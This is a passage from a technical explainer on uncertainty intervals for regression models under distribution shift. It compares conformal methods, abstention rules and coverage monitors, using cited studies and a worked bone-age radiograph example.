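for two positive constants. Two very different inputs then cannot have the same features. One way to achieve this is to build each layer as its input plus a correction and limit the strength of the correction to some α below 1. In l layers of this kind, the constants are (1 − α)^(l−1) and (1 + α)^(l−1). The guarantee can be very loose. With five layers and α = 0.8, it allows distances to shrink to 0.16% of their original size or grow more than tenfold.

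The output layer then approximates a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. A common measure of similarity between two feature vectors at distance r is exp(−r²/2λ²), where λ sets how fast similarity fades. With one training case, a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, the variance at a new input is

$$1-\frac{e^{-r^2/\lambda^2}}{1.1}.$$

It is 0.09 at the training case, 0.67 at a distance of λ, and almost 1 at 3λ. Training also fits λ to source data, so λ can be as wrong outside the source range as a kernel chosen the same way.

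Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues (2023), in *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions*, compared this design with deep quantile regression. The task comes from the Spallation Neutron Source, a particle accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where failing capacitors have caused long shutdowns. The newer type of capacitor loses capacitance with age before it fails. Measuring this loss takes nearly a week, so the networks instead estimated it from simulated voltage and current signals.

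Training used 1,382 simulations with capacitances between 2,900 and 4,000 picofarads (pF). The shifted test used 64 simulations between 2,500 and 2,800 pF, so the unfamiliar cases also had the most worn capacitors. The quantile network estimated the 15.9%, 50% and 84.1% quantiles, and its uncertainty estimate was half the distance between the outer two. Goldenberg and colleagues trained each network 15 times from different starting weights.

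The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) prediction error and the calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between intended and actual coverage over many interval levels. It reaches 0.5 if the intervals never contain the outcome.

| Network | Error, familiar range (pF) | Error, shifted range (pF) | Calibration error, familiar range | Calibration error, shifted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
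| Distance-aware, fixed projection first | 5.2 | 40.5 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Distance-aware, learned first layer | 5.5 | 68.9 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Quantile network | 5.9 | 139 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Dropout network | 8.7 | 146 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The best distance-aware network used a fixed projection that preserves distances among the training cases well. Its error in the shifted range was less than a third of that of the quantile network, which on average did worse than a constant prediction. But the distance-aware layer did not make the intervals more trustworthy. The uncertainty estimates were about equally poor for all four designs, with no significant difference between them.

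The experiment does not show whether the added signal works for deferral, because Goldenberg and colleagues did not test a deferral threshold and calibration error treats intervals that are too narrow and too wide alike. Adding distance awareness also requires more changes than adding a certificate or a density model, because the distance-aware networks used a different architecture and a Gaussian loss instead of the pinball loss. An engineer who wanted to keep the quantile intervals would have to train a second network.

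### Uncertainty-aware CQR

Rossellini and colleagues propose uncertainty-aware CQR as an alternative to the uniform margin. It widens intervals most where several estimates of the same quantile differ. One version scales the margin, and another selects among the competing bounds.

The scaling version works as follows.

1. Obtain B estimates of the lower and upper quantiles from the training data.
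2. Average the estimates to get L(x) and U(x), and compute their standard deviations at each input, g_L(x) and g_U(x).
3. For each calibration case, compute the score
$$E_i=\max\left\{\frac{L(x_i)-y_i}{g_L(x_i)},\;\frac{y_i-U(x_i)}{g_U(x_i)}\right\}.$$
4. Take the same rank of these scores as in ordinary CQR, and call the result t.
5. Output the interval from L(x) − t·g_L(x) to U(x) + t·g_U(x).

An outcome 8 months above the upper bound gets a score of 2 if the estimates of that bound have a standard deviation of 4 months.

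The second version sorts the B estimates and calibrates a rank instead of a margin. With 20 estimates, calibration might choose the third-lowest lower bound and the third-highest upper bound. These bounds are close to the other estimates where the models agree and far from them where the models disagree.

The estimates can come from models trained on resampled data or from different starting weights. They can also come from a single training run, by saving a version of the network after each pass through the data. The reasoning is that networks tend to learn easy cases early and difficult ones late, so predictions that keep changing suggest a difficult input. Saving these versions adds little computation to training, but the system has to store them and run each one on every new input.

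Rossellini and colleagues tested the single-run approach on simulated data with one input between 0 and 1. Near zero, the noise is very small, but the average outcome oscillates rapidly and training cases are scarce. Only about 5 of the 100 cases in each dataset have an input below 0.1. Over 150 datasets, ordinary CQR covered far too few outcomes near zero and too many elsewhere. Both uncertainty-aware versions covered close to 90% of outcomes throughout the range.

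This result depended on a deliberately overfitted network, whose intervals covered far less than 90% of outcomes before calibration. On nine real datasets with quantile forests, the scaling version scored almost the same as ordinary CQR, while the rank version had the best interval score on seven. Rossellini and colleagues point out that quantile models often come close to 90% coverage before calibration, which makes t small, so scaling it has little effect on the intervals.

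That is a serious weakness if a system flags shift by the final width. Suppose the original interval is 20 months wide for both a schoolchild and a newborn. The standard deviation of each bound is 1 month for the schoolchild and 6 months for the newborn, and the deferral threshold is 30 months.

| Calibrated t | Width, schoolchild (months) | Width, newborn (months) | Is the newborn deferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
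| 2 | 24 | 44 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 22.4 | No |
| −0.5 | 19 | 14 | No |

The disagreement about the newborn is the same in every row, but it affects the decision only if the network needed a large correction on source data. If the original intervals were too wide on source data, t is negative and the newborn's interval becomes the narrower of the two. Deferral would work better with a separate threshold on the disagreement.

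Disagreement also misses errors that all the estimates share, as when ensemble members extrapolate along the same slope. Rossellini and colleagues therefore consider their method, uncertainty-aware CQR, better suited to models whose errors come from variance than to those whose errors come from bias. Their real-data tests used random splits, so they do not show how the method behaves under shift.

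### CREDO and EPICSCORE

*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) widens the interval before calibration instead of scaling the correction afterwards. It starts with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible parameter settings instead of one. Each sampled setting gives its own lower and upper quantile for a new input. CREDO discards the most extreme values, uses the outermost remaining ones as the bounds, and then applies an ordinary CQR margin.

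The method can discard fewer values where training data are scarce. With 100 sampled settings, it might drop the 10 lowest lower bounds in a dense region but only the lowest one in a sparse region. The interval's width then has separate parts for noise, lack of knowledge and calibration, so a system could set a threshold on the lack-of-knowledge part alone.

CREDO adds the same margin everywhere, so sparse regions keep their extra width relative to other cases even when the margin is small or negative. This makes CREDO a better basis for a width threshold than the scaling version of uncertainty-aware CQR. But keeping more of the sampled bounds has little effect if they nearly agree. If 100 settings give a newborn upper bounds within one month of each other, keeping them all can raise the bound by at most a month. Cabezas and colleagues mention that this could happen with a Bayesian tree model,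 since trees can predict a constant outside the range of their training data.

Cabezas and colleagues also describe EPICSCORE, a related method from 2025. It uses a Bayesian model to estimate how conformal scores vary with the input, then transforms the scores so that the intervals reflect epistemic uncertainty. Learning this relation can require a large calibration set.

Uncertainty-aware CQR, EPICSCORE and CREDO all keep the usual marginal coverage guarantee, which requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. At the source hospital, they can distribute 90% coverage more sensibly among common and rare cases. At a new hospital, the wider intervals may still serve as a warning, but their coverage is not guaranteed.

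### Weighted CQR with a batch of new inputs

Lawal and colleagues also tested weighted CQR on their seven engineering datasets. This method returns an infinite interval when a new case has too much weight, and they treated each infinite interval as an abstention. They estimated the density ratios with a logistic classifier that separated training inputs from the unlabelled test inputs.

The base model was a set of boosted quantile trees. The weights alone determine whether an interval is finite, so a quantile network with the same calibration cases and classifier would abstain on the same inputs. Its coverage on the remaining inputs could differ.

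The next table shows how often the method abstained and how many outcomes its 95% intervals covered when it answered. ESS is the effective sample size of the calibration set.

| Dataset | Abstained, random split | ESS, mild shift | Abstained, mild shift | Coverage, mild shift | ESS, hard shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1% | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
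| Buildings | 0% | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 0% | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yachts | 31% | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval turbine | 0% | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Aircraft engines | 0% | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air sensor | 0% | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that involve extrapolation. Without shift, it abstained on at most 1% of cases in six of the seven datasets. It therefore detected most of the extrapolation without using any outcomes from the target.

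It also helped under mild shift. On the six datasets with a comparable mild shift, ordinary CQR covered 91% of outcomes on average and 83% in the worst subgroup. For the cases it answered, weighted CQR covered 95% on average and 92% in the worst subgroup.

Some of the abstentions prevented little harm. On the power-plant data, the method abstained on 95% of the hot-weather cases, although prediction errors had grown little there. Sending all those cases to an engineer would create a lot of work for a modest gain in accuracy.

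### Effective sample size

For calibration weights wⱼ, Lawal and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

If 100 calibration cases have equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is 100. If 90 of them have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 5, the ESS drops to about 14, because those 10 cases largely determine the margin.

For a 95% interval, this leads to abstention when a new case's weight exceeds 1/19 of the total calibration weight. If the n calibration weights are scaled to average 1, their total is n and the limit is n/19. When source and target overlap, the average weight among target cases equals the average squared weight among source cases, which is about n/ESS. A target case with this average weight therefore gets a finite interval only if the ESS is at least 19, and a case with a higher weight needs a larger ESS.

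The results under mild shift fit this calculation. The method abstained on more than half the cases for buildings (ESS 12) and yachts (ESS 7), and on at most 1% wherever the ESS was above 120. Low ESS also explains the abstentions on yachts without shift, where the calibration set was tiny and the ESS was only 19.

However, ESS is a poor warning of extrapolation. It was 86 for the naval turbine under hard shift, where the method abstained on every case, but only 64 on the random split of the buildings data, where the method never abstained. ESS measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the calibration cases. If those cases are all equally unlike the target, their weights can be equal and the ESS high. ESS leaves out the new case's own weight, which can make its interval infinite, so a monitoring system should track abstentions too.

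Lawal and colleagues also checked whether errors in the estimated ratios caused the abstentions. Their mild shift assigned rows to the source by a known formula, so on six datasets they could calculate the exact density ratio, which is proportional to exp(1.5·z(v)). The method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights. Coverage was 94% and 95% respectively, which was not a significant difference. On the concrete data, exact weights reduced the effective sample size from 38 to 28 and raised abstention from 26% to 35%. A better classifier would therefore not have reduced abstentions, but more calibration data could have.

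### Wrong answers and conditional shift

Under extrapolation on the concrete data, the method deferred nearly all the risky predictions, answering about 8 of 281 cases in each run. Its 95% intervals covered only 67% of the outcomes in those cases, so an engineer who received one had no reason to trust its stated coverage. About three intervals missed per run, which is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

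Part of the failure may come from the trees, whose predictions stay constant beyond the oldest source specimens while concrete keeps gaining strength with age. The classifier may also contribute, because its smooth logistic formula can assign a moderate density ratio to a specimen older than any in the source, where the true ratio is infinite.

The classifier also needs a batch of images, so it may miss a single unusual one. One newborn among 500 schoolchildren may hardly change the fitted classifier and could receive an ordinary weight. Certificates and feature density can score each image as soon as it arrives.

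None of these signals can detect a pure conditional shift, because they depend only on the inputs. In the two datasets with conditional shifts, weighted CQR still answered 63% of the aircraft-engine cases and 32% of the air-sensor cases. Its coverage on the cases it answered was good, but Lawal and colleagues treat this as an empirical result without a guarantee. The abstentions on the air-sensor data show only that the classifier found a difference between the winter inputs and the earlier ones. To learn whether the sensor's readings still meant the same thing, an operator would have to compare some of them with a reference instrument.

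## Records of models followed over time

A record of one model over months or years shows when coverage fell, whether it recovered and what an engineer could have noticed at the time. The most useful records come from tree-based, linear and other interval models, not quantile networks, so they are better evidence of how data streams change than of how a quantile network's intervals would respond.

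### A pollution sensor in its first winter

Part of the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues uses data from a low-cost sensor device that stood next to a certified analyser on a city road in Italy from March 2004 to April 2005. The models estimate the analyser's hourly carbon monoxide readings from the device's five sensor signals, the temperature and two measures of humidity. In one run, Lawal and colleagues trained the models on hours before December 2004 and followed the 95% intervals through all 2,573 later usable hours.

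Coverage was 93–97% on held-out hours from before December. From December to March, monthly coverage was 86–93% for CQR on boosted trees, 77–84% for an ensemble of networks and 69–74% for a Gaussian process. In CQR's worst month, its intervals missed the true value almost three times as often as intended.

Coverage fell in the first weeks of winter and stayed low, with no sign of the drop in earlier months. The held-out hours were a random sample from the same months as the training data, so good coverage on them was weak evidence that coverage would hold in December.

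This was a retrospective test on field data, with an analyser reading for every hour. An operator who buys a cheap sensor to avoid the cost of an analyser would have few or no such readings. Lawal and colleagues plot coverage by month but not average width, so it is unclear whether the intervals widened in winter.

### Admissions, prices and electricity demand

In a second record, the intervals became narrower just as the predictions got worse. Vietnamese universities publish a quota for each degree programme, and in 2025 a reform replaced their separate early admission rounds with a single national round. Mai and Kang (2026) predicted how many students would enrol in each programme in *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*. They put 90% conformal intervals around the predictions and scaled the widths using a model of how volatile each programme was.

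| | 2024 | 2025, after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89.3% | 74.6% |
| Average width (students) | 65.6 | 51.2 |
| Average error (students) | 11.3 | 18.5 |

The volatility model relied partly on how closely programmes had filled their quotas the year before. In 2024, 63% of programmes filled them exactly, up from 39%, so the model predicted low volatility for 2025. After the reform, only 10% did so in 2025. A rule that deferred programmes with wide intervals would probably have deferred fewer programmes in 2025, when the intervals were least reliable. The comparison is imperfect because almost half the universities had not yet published their 2025 enrolment, and the two columns cover different sets of programmes.

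*Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues, 2024) tested five kinds of quantile model on prices from 2020 and 2021. Prices rose steeply and became much more volatile after September 2021. The models' intervals widened, but none of the models reached its target coverage in those months. The researchers kept refitting the models on a moving window of recent prices, so the extra width came from new outcomes and is not evidence that a fixed model would have widened its intervals.

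de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*, followed a truly fixed quantile model through the 2020 lockdowns. They trained it on British regional data up to the end of 2018 and scored it by its pinball loss over many quantile levels, relative to how much demand varied. The score rose from 0.231 in 2019 to 0.338 in 2020 and 0.454 in 2021, where higher is worse. A version that updated itself with each day's outcomes stayed between 0.201 and 0.209. The fixed model's quantiles were also poorly calibrated, probably because its estimates of average demand had become biased. The study does not report interval widths, so it shows lasting damage from a shift but does not test width as a flag.

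A fixed model's coverage can recover if the old conditions return. In the radio-interference simulations of *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), the fixed model's coverage dropped when conditions changed and did not recover while the new conditions lasted. When conditions switched back, the model had no material loss of coverage.

### Counting misses

Once outcomes are known, the simplest check is to count how many intervals miss them. Suppose experts read 200 radiographs chosen at random from those the system answered. If its 90% intervals contain the true value in 90% of answered cases, 20 misses are expected, with a standard deviation of about 4. If coverage has fallen to 80%, 40 are expected. A natural threshold for an alarm is 30 or more misses, halfway between the two.

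| True coverage | Expected misses | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 1.6% |
| 85% | 30 | 53% |
| 80% | 40 | 97% |

The alarm detects a fall to 80% almost every time but a fall to 85% only about half the time. A hospital that repeats the check every month with 200 new readings has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it can collect only 20 readings a month, each check takes ten months.

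These chances assume that misses are independent. In an hourly pollution record, one bad night can produce a run of misses, so 200 consecutive hours contain much less information than 200 separate radiographs. Misses are easy to count on deferred radiographs because experts read those anyway, but that count describes only the cases that the system did not answer.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total. If coverage is 98% for the first 100 cases and 82% for the next 100, the expected total is 20 misses, the same as with 90% coverage throughout. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) deals with this by computing coverage from many starting times and tracking the largest deviation. When that deviation is too large, the method resets its conformal quantile.

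Another option is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations until their total passes a limit, so it can detect a modest but lasting change. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses one to monitor an image classifier's probabilities. The chart needs only the forecasts and the outcomes.

### Adaptive conformal inference

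Instead of raising an alarm, a system can correct its intervals after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the miss rate that the conformal step aims for. Let α be the intended miss rate and αₜ the one in use at time t. For CQR, the margin is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores. After each outcome, the update is

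$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens later intervals, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one interval in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The total change in αₜ over T outcomes equals γ times the difference between the intended and actual number of misses. But αₜ cannot drift far. Once it falls below zero the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again, and a similar argument limits it from above. Therefore

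$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of data, including one with conditional shift, but it is weak over short periods. With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000.

In the earlier example, a new reading standard raises every bone age by 12 months and lowers coverage from 90% to 56%. Restoring 90% coverage requires a margin of about 9 months on each side, which corresponds to an αₜ of about 0.005 if the calibration scores stay the same. On average, coverage would rise to about 68% after 35 outcomes and 80% after 73. With 20 expert readings a month, reaching 80% would take almost four months. Replacing old calibration scores with recent ones would speed up the recovery.

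In this example, the correction also changes which radiographs the system defers. Every interval widens from 26 months to about 44. With a fixed threshold of 30 months, the system would start deferring every radiograph after about 26 outcomes. The width can therefore respond to a conditional shift once outcomes are used to adjust it, but adding the same margin to every interval doesn't change how the cases rank by width.

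Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on stock-market volatility. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a non-adaptive conformal method clearly failed on them. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed close to 90%, though an average over that long can hide several bad weeks.

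On the French electricity data, Dutot and colleagues found that a version combining several step sizes improved coverage after September 2021, but not enough to reach the target. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting method for sensor networks, combines adaptive updates with a margin based on recent errors. It kept coverage near the target more reliably than the alternatives, but its intervals were wider.

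The step size controls how quickly the intervals adapt and how much they fluctuate, and it is hard to choose. De Vilmarest and colleagues updated quantile models for demand in seven US cities by taking a small step on the pinball loss after each outcome. A step size of 0.01 scored better than 0.001 in 2020 (0.109 against 0.145) but worse in 2021 (0.196 against 0.109). Combining many step sizes gave scores below 0.10 in both years.

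Other work aims to make adaptation faster or more even:

- *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error in coverage over shorter periods, without needing to know the size of the shift in advance.
- *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates past errors as new data arrive. It keeps the same update for αₜ, and with it the long-run guarantee.

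Intervals can have good long-run coverage without being useful. Dutot and colleagues point out that a method could reach 90% coverage by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one otherwise. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) counts infinite intervals as covered but leaves them out of the average width. If 100 of 1,000 intervals are infinite and 100 of the finite ones miss, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage among the 900 finite intervals is 89%.

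Adaptation can also hide a shift from anyone who monitors only coverage, because the updates keep pulling coverage back towards 90%. An engineer should therefore also monitor αₜ or the margin. In the bone-age example, a fall in αₜ from 0.1 to 0.005 would be clear evidence that the model's original intervals no longer fit the data.

### Conformal test martingales

If the hospital checks the model after every 200 outcomes, it must wait for the end of each block, and false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. Conformal test martingales avoid both problems by treating monitoring as a series of bets against exchangeability. Each new case gets a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes money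 on average.

A simple bet for CQR scores starts with a wealth of 1. It doubles the wealth whenever the p-value is 0.1 or less and multiplies it by 8/9 otherwise. Under exchangeability, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

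Suppose a shift raises the share of such low p-values from 10% to 20%, much like a fall in coverage from 90% to 80%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of

$$0.2\ln 2+0.8\ln\tfrac{8}{9}\approx 0.044$$

per outcome, and the wealth reaches 100 after roughly 104 outcomes if the shift is there from the start. A late shift takes longer to detect, because this bet slowly loses money while nothing is wrong. After 500 ordinary outcomes the typical wealth is about a hundred-millionth of its starting value, and detection then takes more than 500 further outcomes. Restarting the bet at different times reduces this delay.

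*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes another cause of delay. Scores from after the shift join the pool used for ranking, so later shifted cases gradually look normal. Conditional conformal martingales, a method from 2026, avoid this by comparing every new score with a fixed reference set. They subtract a penalty from the evidence because a finite reference set only approximates the source distribution.

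The choice of score determines which shifts a martingale can detect. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses scores based only on inputs for covariate shift and scores that use the label for conditional shift. *WATCH* builds its martingales from weighted conformal p-values. In all these designs, a score that depends on the outcome can't be computed until the outcome is known.

### Monitoring without outcomes

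An engineer can follow average interval width and the deferral rate from the first day, because both can be calculated without outcomes. The table compares them with the other monitors.

| Monitor | Needs outcomes? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average width or deferral rate | No | Conditional shift with unchanged inputs; unfamiliar inputs with ordinary widths |
| Martingale on input scores | No | Conditional shift with unchanged inputs; changes that do not affect the chosen score |
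| Count of misses | Yes | Small losses of coverage; high and low coverage that cancel out |
| Martingale on CQR scores | Yes | Changes that leave the distribution of scores the same; late shifts, for a long time |

Monitors that don't use outcomes can also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as a larger share of hard cases whose intervals have the right coverage. A count of misses would not change in that case, which is an advantage if the hospital cares only about coverage.

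An unusually low deferral rate is also a warning. On the cell-nuclei images, the variance threshold deferred almost nothing, more than ten standard deviations below the expected number of deferrals. A monitor that checked for changes in both directions would have raised an alarm, but one that checked only for increases would have missed the drop. The narrower intervals in the Vietnamese data could have given a similar warning before the 2025 outcomes arrived.

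In two scenarios of *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, the change went undetected in about a quarter of the simulation runs. A hospital that can afford some expert readings should therefore keep counting how many fall outside the prediction intervals, even if it also monitors interval widths.

None of these monitors identifies which patient's radiograph to defer. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that conformal martingales test a whole process and do not replace screening for individual outliers. Suppose the system produces intervals for 2,000 radiographs, experts check 200 of them, and the alarm correctly signals that coverage has fallen to 80%. About 400 of the 2,000 intervals have missed the true value, instead of the 200 expected at the intended 90% coverage, and most of those results have already reached doctors unchecked. The hospital can send every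 new radiograph to a person until it has recalibrated or retrained the model. To defer only the risky ones, it still needs a signal that identifies them.
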